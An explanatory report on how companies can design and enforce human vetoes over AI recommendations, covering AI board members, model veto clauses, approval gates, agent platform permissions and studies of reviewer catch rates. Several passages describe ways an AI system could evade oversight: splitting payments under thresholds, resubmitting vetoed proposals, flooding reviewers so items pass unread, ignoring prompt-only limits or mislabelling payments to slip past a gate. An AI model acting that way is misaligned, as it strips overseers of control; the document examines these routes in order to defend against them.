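Mozzarelli and Schneider think a final human veto over an AI's strategic recommendations is too little. A reviewer who has to judge whether a merger plan is right in every respect, and not only whether it harms someone's rights, has a practically unlimited number of things to check. Holding her responsible for whatever she misses would come close to making her liable regardless of fault. They compare her to the driver of a self-driving car that hands back control just before a crash.

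They also don't want to ban AI from strategic decisions, because managers would use it secretly. They cite a Salesforce survey of 14,000 workers in which more than a quarter used AI at work, over half of them without their employer's formal approval.

Mozzarelli and Schneider propose instead a joint process, in which the law would judge how directors and the system work together from the start. A decision made with AI should be legally equivalent to the same decision made without it, so cooperation between human and machine would have to be as good as adequate cooperation between humans. If nobody could show that the system left room for a real board discussion, the board should not use it for that decision. The standard is attractive but unfinished, because Mozzarelli and Schneider leave it to later work to say what "equivalent" requires. Until that is settled, a board cannot tell whether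 it complies. Montagnani and Passador propose a smaller change, which would keep directors' present duties and have courts examine more closely how directors used the system.

### AI systems in the boardroom

A few organisations have announced AI board members. The announcements tend to promise more than the systems have the legal power to do.

Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company claimed the least for its AI system. In 2024 it announced "a new Board Observer position" for the system, named Aiden Insight, in a notice quoted in Ospanov's *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (2025). Aiden follows the directors' discussions and offers analysis and recommendations. Bana and Julka describe it as non-voting, so it can neither pass nor block a decision. It may still influence the directors because it can offer advice while they are deliberating.

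In September 2025 the government of Kazakhstan, the only shareholder of the sovereign wealth fund Samruk-Kazyna, elected an AI system called SKAI to the fund's board. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) presented SKAI as an independent member "with voting rights". Marabai (2025) reported the vote for Euronews in *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?*

The fund's later accounts describe a more modest role for SKAI. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), SKAI's contribution to its first meeting was a report on how much the fund had bought from Kazakh manufacturers. The account again mentions SKAI's voting rights but describes no vote. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* shows that SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings after its election, and describes the board's use of AI as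 analysing data and preparing recommendations. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists SKAI as one of eight members but not as one of the four independent directors. KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026) gives the board "eight people", a total that is correct only if it includes SKAI, so the local stock exchange seems to count SKAI as a person.

It is doubtful whether SKAI can legally be a director. Kazakh company law, like Delaware's, allows only natural persons on a board. The fund told an association of minority shareholders that a special law lets its sole shareholder elect its board members. Ospanov, a lawyer at the Central Asian firm Unicase, objects that this law determines who chooses the directors but not who is eligible.

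He also asks how SKAI would vote in practice. Kazakh directors may not delegate their functions, but someone has to give SKAI its papers. Someone also has to sign its ballot when the fund's board votes by post or electronically without meeting, as it did on 16 of 21 occasions in 2025. Whoever configures the system and signs for it could in effect control its vote.

A shareholder, or a director who opposed the decision or missed the meeting, can challenge an unlawful board decision in court. Here the only shareholder is the government that elected SKAI, so a challenge looks unlikely. Ospanov still advises investors to get a written promise of compensation in case a court annuls a decision that SKAI took part in.

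Even if the vote is valid, one vote in eight does not give SKAI a veto. If the seven humans split four to three, SKAI could produce a tie, and the fund's rules would decide whether a tie blocks the proposal.

### When the AI holds the veto

Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital firm, became known in 2014 for its algorithm VITAL, which analysed possible investments in biotechnology. Bana and Julka repeat the common report that VITAL had a vote on these investments. Mozzarelli and Schneider attribute that report to the media and add that VITAL was never a director under Hong Kong law. The human board members regarded it as a member "with observer status" and kept all the legal duties.

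According to some accounts, VITAL could also block investments, because the firm would not invest without its support. If so, that power rested on an agreement among the humans, who could presumably end it at any time. A Delaware board could adopt a similar policy, but it would be wise to keep the power to overrule the system, because the board has to remain in charge of the company.

An AI veto reverses the usual roles, since humans propose investments and the system blocks them. This can prevent a rash investment, but a mistaken veto is harder to notice than a bad investment, which shows up in the accounts. The firm may never learn that it missed a good investment unless someone tracks the companies it turned down.

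A human veto would not correct such a mistake. If the shop chain's director and its AI system could each veto closures, a shop would close only when both agreed. Loss-making shops would then tend to stay open unless the director could also override the system.

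## What must a binding veto specify?

A company's veto rule needs to be more specific than a promise that managers will exercise "meaningful oversight". *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) points out that government policies don't count rubber-stamping as meaningful oversight but set no standard for what does count.

A usable veto rule must specify which recommendations it covers, who reviews them, what information the reviewer sees, how long she has to decide and what happens if she doesn't respond. It must also specify whether she has to give reasons, when the AI may make a vetoed recommendation again, who can overrule her and what protects her from punishment for a veto.

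### Which recommendations it covers

A spending threshold, usually the first rule companies think of, is easy to avoid. If the shop chain requires review above £100,000, its system could end a shop's lease, cleaning contract and deliveries without review in three separate steps of £40,000 each. The threshold has to apply to the combined value of related steps.

Reversibility is often a better guide than cost to which decisions need a veto. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling companies' AI agents, suggests human approval for actions such as permanently blocking a bank account or restarting a safety-critical industrial process. The number of people affected also matters, since a new staff rota may cost nothing and still disrupt the lives of 2,000 people. The AI's level of authority matters too. A closure that the directors worked out themselves needs less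 protection than one the AI selected, even if the AI drafted the letters in both cases.

The rule also needs a default for actions nobody thought of. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks some actions outright, allows some low-risk ones and sends everything else to a human. This default is safe but can produce so many requests that people approve them by reflex. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds a middle tier, in which the user gets a notice and perhaps 30 seconds to cancel. That might be enough time to review a draft email, but not a decision to end a lease.

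Any action that could change an AI system's own permissions or oversight should need human review, whatever it costs. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing service whose agents may freely edit files in the user's project folders but must ask before writing elsewhere in the home directory, because a change there could alter their own permissions. Similarly, the shop chain's system should not be able to raise the spending threshold or replace the reviewer without a human's approval.

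Some designs use the AI's own confidence to trigger human review. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Microsoft's Agent Framework lets an agent refer a decision to a human when its confidence falls below a threshold. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, argues that an AI's authority should depend mainly on evidence that others have validated, not on the confidence it reports. A system that overlooks a new housing estate may be very confident in its forecast, so high confidence is a poor reason to skip a review, even though low confidence is a sensible reason to add one.

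Models can follow clear triggers. In one part of *DelegationBench* (2026), AI models received a written policy and a task, and they acted without the required approval in only 2 of 600 cases. Each test concerned a specific action, such as permanently deleting a file instead of moving it to the trash. A rule about "significant business impact" would be much harder for both people and models to apply.

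### Who holds the veto

The rule should name one person and a deputy. If it names "management", each manager can assume that another has read the file. If two people share the veto, the rule should say that either can block a recommendation alone.

The veto rule should exclude as reviewers anyone who runs the AI system and anyone whose bonus depends on the predicted savings. The manager of a shop threatened by the recommendation has the opposite interest, so she should not hold the veto either. The reviewer should still hear from her, because she knows things the system may have missed.

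Seniority alone does not qualify someone to hold a veto. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it in bail decisions. Bail is very different from retail, but a company could also check how its reviewers' past vetoes turned out before it reappoints them.

### What she sees and how long she has

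The reviewer has to know exactly what will happen if she says yes. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one programmer reported that he had approved an action expecting one thing and the agent had done another. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a safeguard against this, in which the software stores a snapshot of the proposed action, including its details and a risk assessment, and resumes from that exact point after approval.

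A snapshot describes the action but not the reasons for or against it, so the operations director also needs the sales and rent figures, the main evidence against closing, and at least one source outside the system, such as the shop manager. If the system proposes several closures together, she should see them in one list but decide on each one separately.

The reviewer's time limit should start when she has the complete file. It should also depend on how many files she has, since ten working days is more than enough to review one shop closure but too short for 60. *Agent-First Tool API* lets an agent do other work while it waits for an answer, but the veto rule should forbid any work that assumes the answer will be yes, such as running down a shop's stock.

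### What silence means

Suppose a reviewer at a large retailer receives 60 recommendations a month to end suppliers' contracts but has time to read only 40. If six of the 60 are mistaken and the mistakes are spread evenly, two of them will be among the 20 she doesn't read.

| If silence means | What happens to the 20 unread recommendations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The company drops all 20 | It loses 18 sound recommendations |
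| Execution | All 20 take effect | Two good suppliers lose their contracts |
| Waiting | All 20 join next month's pile | She then has 80 to read |

Lapsing into execution produces fewer errors here, but the errors may be much more expensive. Let *p* be the share of unread recommendations that are mistaken, *M* the cost of carrying out a mistaken one and *B* the cost of blocking a sound one. Refusal is the cheaper default when

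*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *B*.

With one recommendation in ten mistaken, refusing the unread recommendations is cheaper than executing them if wrongly terminating a supplier costs more than nine times as much as keeping one that should have been dropped. If losing a good supplier costs £100,000 and keeping a poor one costs £5,000, executing the 20 unread recommendations costs £200,000 and refusing them costs £90,000. The reviewer's skill doesn't affect this comparison, because she doesn't open these files.

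The better default can change as the system improves. If only one recommendation in 100 is mistaken, the same 20 files cost an average of £20,000 under execution and £99,000 under refusal. To use this comparison, a company needs a good estimate of *p*, which it can get by having someone check a random sample of the unread files. For small price changes that the company can reverse the next day, *M* is low and execution is usually the better default anyway.

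The default also affects how people behave. If silence blocks a recommendation, managers who wanted the 20 unread ones will complain, and the reviewer may approve them unread to clear the backlog. The result is then the same as if silence meant approval, except that she has signed every one. This worry is realistic, since about a fifth of the 107 software practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions on permissions said they approved agents' requests by default.

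If recommendations take effect unless the reviewer vetoes them, nobody may notice that she is overloaded until a supplier complains. The system can also get more recommendations through unread by sending more of them. If she can read 40, then sending 100 instead of 60 means that 60 take effect unread instead of 20. If recommendations need her approval, sending more doesn't get more through unless she starts approving without reading. A rule that treats silence as approval therefore needs a cap on the number of open cases. It should also stop the system from setting the order in which she reads them, because the order determines which ones go unread.

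*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* lets an organisation either end an unanswered request or hold it. Holding requests helps during a temporary rush but doesn't solve a permanent shortage of reviewers' time. If 60 cases arrive each month and reviewers can decide only 40, the backlog reaches 120 cases after six months, or three months' work.

A company can set different defaults for different actions when a human reviewer doesn't respond. It should normally block actions that are hard to undo and may allow those that are easy to reverse, subject to the legal tests for decisions about individuals.

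### Reasons for yes and reasons for no

Many companies would instinctively ask a reviewer to explain her decision only when she disagrees with the AI. She can then accept a recommendation with one click, but to veto it she has to write an explanation that her boss may later criticize. In a borderline case at the end of a long day, that may be enough to make her accept the recommendation.

Medical researchers have used this effect deliberately. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, tested a prompt that asked doctors to justify prescribing antibiotics for respiratory infections when guidelines advised against it. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, which reports an earlier pilot, explains that other clinicians could read the justification and that,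 if the doctor left it blank, the patient's record noted that the doctor had given none. A doctor who cancelled the prescription did not have to write anything.

In the main trial, inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% among doctors who saw the prompt and from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control group, according to MDedge's *Behavioral interventions cut inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*. The smaller pilot had found no significant effect, according to *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, which reviews both. The prompt also reminded doctors of the guidelines, so the demand for reasons may not explain the whole difference. Pushing doctors toward the guidelines was useful because the guidelines were a good standard. A company that used an AI's recommendation as the standard instead would discourage justified vetoes as well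 as mistaken ones.

Poland's job centres had a one-sided rule. Staff could change the software's classification of an unemployed person, but the change was recorded and they had to type a justification, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Early figures in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* show that staff overrode the software in just under 1 in 100 cases. The typing requirement was probably not the main reason for this low rate, since AlgorithmWatch reports that most staff lacked time to consider cases in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors.

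Decisions can shift substantially even when a veto requires only a brief reason. From June 2011, judges in Kentucky received recommendations to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, and could refuse by giving a reason of a few words, such as "flight risk". Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates that the recommendations increased these lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, although judges already had access to the algorithm's risk ratings. She suggests that judges felt safer because they could share the blame for a bad outcome with the recommendation's designers. The requirement to give reasons began at the same time, so it may have contributed a little.

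A company that asks for no reasons avoids favoring either decision, but it has no evidence that anyone reviewed the recommendations, which is the problem Uber had in Amsterdam. Asking for reasons for both approvals and vetoes is fairer. At five minutes each, writing reasons for all 60 supplier cases would take five hours a month.

Even when a form requires written reasons for both approvals and vetoes, a veto takes more effort. A reviewer who agrees with the AI can paste in its summary, while one who disagrees has to write her reasons from scratch. The form could instead ask her for the best argument against her decision, in her own words, whichever way she decides. None of these studies tested requiring reasons for both approvals and vetoes, so a company that does this should watch for stock phrases.

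### When the AI tries again

If a veto doesn't limit resubmission, a system can repeat a rejected proposal until the reviewer tires or a deputy is on duty. Suppose the reviewer mistakenly approves a bad proposal 10% of the time, independently on each attempt. A bad proposal submitted up to five times then has a 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, chance of being approved.

A sensible rule lets a vetoed proposal return, since rents and sales change, but only with a new fact or a materially different action. New wording or a second run of the same forecast is not enough. The proposal should go back to the same reviewer, with her earlier veto attached and the changes marked.

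*Agent-First Tool API* describes sending the reviewer's reasons back to the agent after a refusal. These can help the agent correct a mistake, but they can also help it find wording that will get the same plan approved. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. The operations director could then specify either that this plan for a shop is wrong or that the shop should stay open, which would determine whether the system offers another plan. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, so approving ten closures would not authorise an eleventh.

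### Who may overrule her

A binding veto must specify who, if anyone, can override it. A reviewer whom the chief executive can overrule is only an adviser. But if nobody can overrule the reviewer, one employee's mistake may do serious damage, and the board may no longer be in charge of the company as the law requires.

The usual answer is to let only the board overrule a veto. The directors should hear the reviewer, vote and record their reasons, so that the decision becomes their own. The team that runs the AI should never have this power. The company should also count how often the board overrules vetoes, because a reviewer who is reversed nine times out of ten has little real power.

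### How to protect the reviewer

A company can undermine a veto through the targets it sets for reviewers, even if the veto rule stays the same. Ross and Herman (2023), reporting for the health news site STAT, obtained internal documents from NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth. NaviHealth used an algorithm to predict how long patients would need rehabilitation in nursing homes. Its 2023 target for case managers was to keep stays within 1% of the prediction across all their patients. If the algorithm predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, the target allowed them 101 days in total.

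Former employees told Ross and Herman that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal. The case managers decided whether to press for more care or recommend refusal to the doctor who made the final decision. UnitedHealth said it did not push staff to use the tool to deny care. It said that medical directors made these decisions under Medicare's rules, and that the target was one of several performance measures. The dispute has also reached the courts, where the two sides were still arguing in February 2026 over what evidence the company had to hand over (UnitedHealth Group, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses*, 2026).

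Reviewers can also feel pressure without a target. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that just before a re-election vote, judges were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards.

The European Union's directive on platform work, which covers companies such as ride-hailing apps, has wording that others could copy. It requires that the people who oversee automated decisions have the authority to override them and protection from dismissal, discipline and "other adverse treatment" for doing so. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put this into national law. A company's own rule should also ban targets for agreeing with the AI, including indirect ones such as a quota of completed closures, but it need not protect a reviewer who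 never opens the files.

### A model clause for the shop chain

This illustrative clause requires approval for closures because they are hard to undo. A real company would need its own figures and legal advice.

> This clause covers any AI recommendation to close a shop permanently, and any step that would make closure hard to avoid, such as ending the lease. It also covers changes to the AI system's own permissions. The operations director is the reviewer, and the property director replaces her when she is away. Neither may act if their pay depends on closures or the resulting savings. For each shop, the reviewer receives the exact action proposed, the figures behind it, the main evidence against it and the shop manager's comments. She has ten working days from receiving the complete files, and at most ten shops to review at a time. A recommendation takes effect only if she approves it in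 writing. If she does not answer in time, it lapses and may return once, a month later. She records her main reason for approving or vetoing, but a veto stands even if the reason is missing. After a veto, the system may not propose closing the same shop for six months unless it presents an important fact that she did not have. The same reviewer decides. Only the board may overrule a veto, after hearing her and recording its reasons. The company may not penalise her for a good-faith decision, or set targets for how often she agrees with the system.

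### Three test cases

If a surveyor finds on a Friday evening that a shop's ceiling is unsafe, the manager can lock the doors at once, because the clause covers only permanent closures. An urgent permanent closure is harder. For example, a landlord might offer £150,000 to end a lease if the company agrees by Monday. The director can approve this over the weekend, but if neither she nor her deputy reads the file, the company loses the offer. The company could add a fast track with a shorter deadline, but a closure should still be blocked if nobody responds, because otherwise anyone who could create a deadline could bypass the director.

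The clause splits a batch of 20 closures into two groups of ten, so the review takes up to four weeks. At three hours a file, each group needs 30 hours of the director's time, which is demanding but possible. However, if two neighbouring shops are both losing money, closing one could send enough customers to the other to save it. If the shops are in different groups, the director may approve the first closure before she sees the second. The clause should therefore require that she receive the full list at the start and that no notices go out until she has decided on every shop.

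Point 7 should let a vetoed proposal return early if it addresses the reason the director gave. Suppose she vetoes a closure because the forecast left out a new housing estate. If the system submits the same forecast three weeks later with a more persuasive summary, point 7 correctly blocks it. But if the system adds the estate to the forecast and still predicts a loss, point 7 blocks that too, because the director already knew about the estate, even though the system has corrected the mistake she identified.

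The system might also stop proposing closure and instead recommend opening the shop for only four hours a day. It is unclear whether this makes closure "hard to avoid" under point 1. The clause should let the director decide, because shorter hours could drive away enough customers to make closure unavoidable.

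## How can a veto be enforced before a recommendation takes effect?

The most reliable way to enforce a veto is to make the AI system unable to carry out its own recommendations. Under the shop chain's clause, no closure takes effect until the operations director approves it in writing, but software that has the password to the company's bank account could still release money without that approval. The company has to keep the password where the AI cannot reach it and have a separate program release the money only when it finds a valid approval.

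An easier option is to write the veto clause into the AI's instructions. Models usually follow such instructions, but even at the low failure rate in DelegationBench, a company whose system proposes 3,000 payments a year could expect about ten to go out unapproved. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), warns that agents may bypass or "forget" limits that exist only in their prompts. It recommends enforcing human approval through the surrounding system where possible.

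### One payment from proposal to bank

Suppose the shop chain's system recommends closing a shop and paying the landlord £60,000 to end the lease early. An enforced approval could work like this:

1. The AI writes a proposal that states the payee, bank account, amount and purpose. It has no password or key with which to make the payment.
2. A separate program, the gate, compares the proposal with the company's rules. Because the payment would end a lease, the gate holds it and notifies the director.
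3. The gate saves an exact copy of the proposal and of the file the director will see. It also computes a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character.
4. The director logs in to an account the AI cannot use, reads the file and approves. Her approval carries the fingerprint and is valid for one payment within five working days.
5. A payment program, which holds the bank password, checks that the approval came from the director, matches the fingerprint and has not expired. It also checks that nobody has used or withdrawn the approval, and then it pays.
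6. The gate stores the proposal, the file, the decision and the bank's confirmation in a log that neither the AI nor its operators can edit.

If the landlord sends new bank details the next day, the fingerprint no longer matches and the director has to approve the payment again. The second approval guards against a common fraud, in which someone changes the account number on a genuine invoice. The company could let some harmless changes through, such as a lower price, if its rules list them in advance.

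An approval needs an expiry date because the facts behind it can change. The request for approval needs a time limit for the same reason. Cloudflare, which sells tools for building agents, offers one kind of approval request that can stay open for months or years. In that time the landlord may cut the rent, which could make the shop worth keeping.

Contracts can go through the same steps, with the company's electronic signature in place of the bank password. An exchange of emails can sometimes create a contract too, so an AI that can email suppliers freely might commit the company to a deal before the director has seen it. The gate should therefore also hold any message that makes or accepts an offer.

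### Older controls on money

Companies had similar controls long before they had AI. Under separation of duties, the employee who adds a new supplier to the accounts does not also approve its invoices and pay them, so nobody can steal by inventing a supplier unless a colleague helps. In the lease example, the AI proposes, the director approves and the payment program pays.

This separation fails if the AI works through the director's own login, because it can then approve its own proposals and the log will show her name. IMDA recommends giving every agent its own identity, linked to a responsible person or department, and recording on whose behalf it acts. It also suggests preventing people from giving an agent more authority than they have. A veto requires a stricter limit, under which an agent working for the director does not inherit her power to approve.

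Spending limits are easy to write into software. *Understanding Cedar policies*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives an example rule that lets a user called John process refunds below $500. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes rules that keep a running total under a budget, which a company can use to catch split payments. These rules cover only the current session, so an agent that makes one £40,000 payment in each of three sessions might pass the check every time. To catch this, the company would need to keep a total across all sessions and agents in its own accounts.

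Many companies also require two signatures on large payments. The gate can apply the same rule by blocking a recommendation until both the operations director and the finance director have approved the same fingerprint, which gives each of them a veto. A second AI system may help check the first, but it should not count as a signature, because it may miss the same errors and nobody can hold it responsible.

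### How agent platforms sort actions

Agent platforms commonly block some actions, allow others and send the rest to a person. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses the labels "forbidden", "allow" and "prompt" for commands that would run outside its protected workspace. If several rules apply to a command, Codex applies the strictest, according to OpenAI's *Rules*, which describes the feature as experimental.

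Codex also checks commands separately when an agent joins them in a simple chain. If one command prepares files for saving and the next deletes the whole disk, permission for the first does not cover the second. Codex checks more complicated scripts as a single unit. A business gate needs a similar rule so that, when one document proposes renewing a cleaning contract and ending a lease, approval of the renewal does not cover the lease.

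Codex always asks for approval before it uses an outside tool that carries a "destructive" label, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. This protection works only if the tool's maker has applied the label.

Companies can also build their own agents with OpenAI's software. In an example from OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the developer marks a customer service agent's tool for cancelling orders as needing approval. When the agent tries to use the tool, the software pauses the run, saves its state and lists the pending action. The run continues from the same point after a decision. OpenAI advises developers to put checks next to the tool that causes the effect, because some of its other checks cover only the first or last agent in a chain. For cybersecurity work, it recommends showing a separate reviewer the exact action and blocking the action if the review times out.

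Amazon places the check outside the agent. Its service, which became generally available in March 2026, intercepts an agent's requests to use tools and checks them against central rules. Compliance staff can change these rules without touching the agent's code, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The service refuses any request that no rule permits, and AWS specifies that a single "forbid" rule overrides any number of permissions. The service can only allow or refuse a request, but a company can write a rule that refuses a transfer unless someone has approved it earlier in the session.

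Staff can write the rules in plain English, and the service translates them into code. It also looks for rules that are too loose, too strict or impossible to satisfy. Someone still has to read the result, because software cannot check whether the company meant £5,000 or £50,000.

A company can install this service and still not have a binding veto. The service checks only requests that pass through Amazon's gateway, so an agent with a bank password stored elsewhere can avoid it. It also has a log-only mode, useful for testing, which records the requests it would have refused but lets them through. A company that never switches from this mode to enforcement has only a nominal veto.

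Whoever controls an AI agent's permission settings can decide whether the veto applies. According to *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has five permission levels, and the loosest has no gates. Codex lets administrators impose restrictive rules on users, which is safer than letting each employee choose.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore's government launched its framework for AI agents at Davos in January 2026. The ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for companies. IMDA revised it in May after comments from more than 60 companies. The framework is guidance, so a company that ignores it does not break the law.

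IMDA recommends human approval before high-stakes actions, such as final decisions in healthcare, and before irreversible ones, such as payments. It also suggests approval when an agent does something unusual, for example choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. For high-risk actions, a company can require a written justification before the reviewer approves or rejects them.

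IMDA advises blocking an agent's action if the reviewer is unreachable or no approval policy covers the action. It also advises companies to test their gates by attempting forbidden actions before they start using an agent.

The framework's case studies include Dayos, an automation company that uses an agent for its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether human review was realistic. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, though a reviewer regularly audits a sample. Another 30% need an engineer's approval. The agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

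Terminal 3, a data company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that limits expense claims and caps the total bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any it doesn't allow. The agent never sees salaries or bank details. The credential is closer to a spending limit than to a veto over each payment, so a mistaken expense claim within the limits could still go through.

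Both accounts explain how the companies designed their systems, but they give no figures for how often the controls failed.

### How much one approval covers

An approval that covers several actions saves time, but the reviewer then agrees to actions she has not seen. The systems that OpenAI and IMDA describe differ widely in how much one approval covers. CodeBuddy, in the table below, is a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent.

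| System | What one approval can cover |
|---|---|
| Codex | A type of command in all later runs, once the user adds it to the allowed list |
| OpenAI's software for building agents | One action, or every use of the same tool for the rest of the run |
| CodeBuddy | File edits for one session, or certain system commands permanently |
| Terminal 3's payroll agent | One month's payroll, up to a ceiling |
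| The shop chain's gate | One exact payment within five working days |

Permanent approval can make sense for a programmer who runs the same harmless test 50 times a day. As a safeguard, Tencent's CodeBuddy can request approval again if a command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious. A shop closure, however, happens once and is hard to undo, so approving the next one in advance has little benefit.

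### A test with a simulated robot

In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested a gate on a simulated robot arm with a mobile base. In a setting the robot shared with people, its software requested medium- and high-risk actions, some with human approval and some without. The gate blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval. When the team removed the gate, all of them went ahead.

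The team generated the approvals at random instead of asking people to decide, so the experiment tested the mechanism and not human judgment, as the team points out. One would also expect a perfect score from a design with only one path from the software to the robot's motors. The score shows that the program worked in simulation as its designers intended.

In their broader and more informative test of 1,000 trials, the robot's software attempted 507 unauthorised actions, and the checks blocked 490. The other 17 went through the checks but were allowed because the rules missed something about the context, such as an action being acceptable in one setting but not in another. The checks blocked none of the 493 authorised actions, although the team expects some false alarms in real use, where the line between authorised and unauthorised actions is less clear.

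The shop chain could have the same problem if its AI labelled the £60,000 as "property costs" and the gate relied on that label. The payment would go out without the director's approval, even though the gate had checked it. A better gate would look up the payee and the lease in the company's own records.

The checks before each action almost always took less than a millionth of a second, so the delay in a veto comes from the human. If the gate crashes, Qin and colleagues' design halts everything, though they acknowledge that this could cause failures when time is short. A shop closure can wait until the gate works again, but the company needs a manual procedure with its own approval for paying urgent bills.

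### Enforcing the veto on people

Qin and colleagues draw on a distinction between regimentation, which blocks a forbidden action before it happens, and sanctioning, which penalises it afterwards. A gate can block the AI, but a manager can still copy its recommendation into the bank's website and pay the landlord himself, so the company also needs sanctions. Its disciplinary rules should cover anyone who carries out a recommendation without the required approval, gives an agent a password or turns off the gate. They should also apply to senior executives, who are in the best position to order an exception.

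Internal auditors can look for such cases by starting with the bank statement and checking whether each payment that needed approval has an earlier approval with the same payee and amount. If they started with the gate's log, they would miss any payment that never went through the gate. They should also check who can change the rules and who holds the passwords. IMDA recommends keeping undeletable records of agents' failures.

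The board needs a shorter account, such as a quarterly report showing that the AI made 60 recommendations, of which the reviewer might have approved 41, vetoed nine and let ten lapse. The report should also show how many vetoes the board overruled and how many recommendations went ahead without approval. That last number should be zero, and the directors should hear about any exception at once. A large number of lapsed recommendations suggests that the reviewer has too little time. For a Delaware company, the report could form part of the monitoring system that the board has to set up anyway.

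A company that buys its AI from a supplier depends partly on the supplier for enforcement. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) conclude that no single party can make agents reliable and secure, because responsibility is spread across developers, users and cloud providers. IMDA advises companies to settle in the contract who is responsible for security, performance and data protection. They should also ask for access keys that work only for specific tasks, a separate identity for each agent and logs of the tools it uses. If the supplier cannot provide these, the company can give the agent less to do.

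The contract should also require the supplier to give notice before it changes the model or adds actions, since an update could let the AI bypass the veto. The drug company MSD limits this risk by confining agents built into purchased software to that software's own systems by default.

The company should also tell landlords and suppliers which people can sign on its behalf. Otherwise a court might hold the company to an agreement the director never approved, because its agent appeared to have authority to make it.

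### What the records can prove

If the gate is the only route to the bank and the auditors can match every payment to an approval, the company can show that no payment went ahead unapproved. It can also show which file the director received and when she decided. The company could then answer some questions that Uber could not answer in Amsterdam, but a record of approvals alone would not show that the reviewers had influenced any outcome.

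A recorded approval may not show that there was a human reviewer. OpenAI's sample code for the customer service agent prints a message that approval is required, then approves every pending action automatically. The code is meant to demonstrate the mechanism, and OpenAI states that either "a person or policy" may give the approval. But a company that copied the code unchanged would have an approval for every action without involving a human. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends logging the reviewer's identity and the time of each decision. The shop chain could also require the director to touch a physical security key, which an AI cannot do.

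A log that names the director still doesn't prove that she thought about the case. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or modify an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, because low rejection rates and short response times can be signs of rubber-stamping. These figures are more useful for detecting careless review than for confirming careful review. A director who approves a 12-page file after four seconds has not read it, but she may not have read it even if she kept it open for 20 minutes.

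## Do reviewers stop bad recommendations?

Reviewers stop some bad recommendations, but in recent experiments they approved many they should have blocked. Paid testers supervising a coding agent caught about one dangerous command in seven. People supervising a simulated personal assistant blocked about 60% of the actions that went beyond their instructions. Hospital radiologists did much better in at least one large study, in which they were usually right when they disagreed with an AI system.

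The catch rate is the share of bad recommendations that a reviewer blocks, and it shows whether the veto works. It is easy to confuse with the approval rate, which is the share of all recommendations that the reviewer lets through. Companies can read the approval rate from their logs.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask users for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a separate AI classifier checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared the classifier with human reviewers.

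Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also counted the commands that only one of the two blocked, and the other figures in this table follow by subtraction.

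| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both checks and letting either one block a command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode stopped alone. The testers caught about 5% of the commands auto mode missed, lower than their overall rate. They seem to have noticed mainly the commands that were easiest to recognise as dangerous.

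Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain a change to the product, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also weren't risking their own files, and people may read more carefully when they are.

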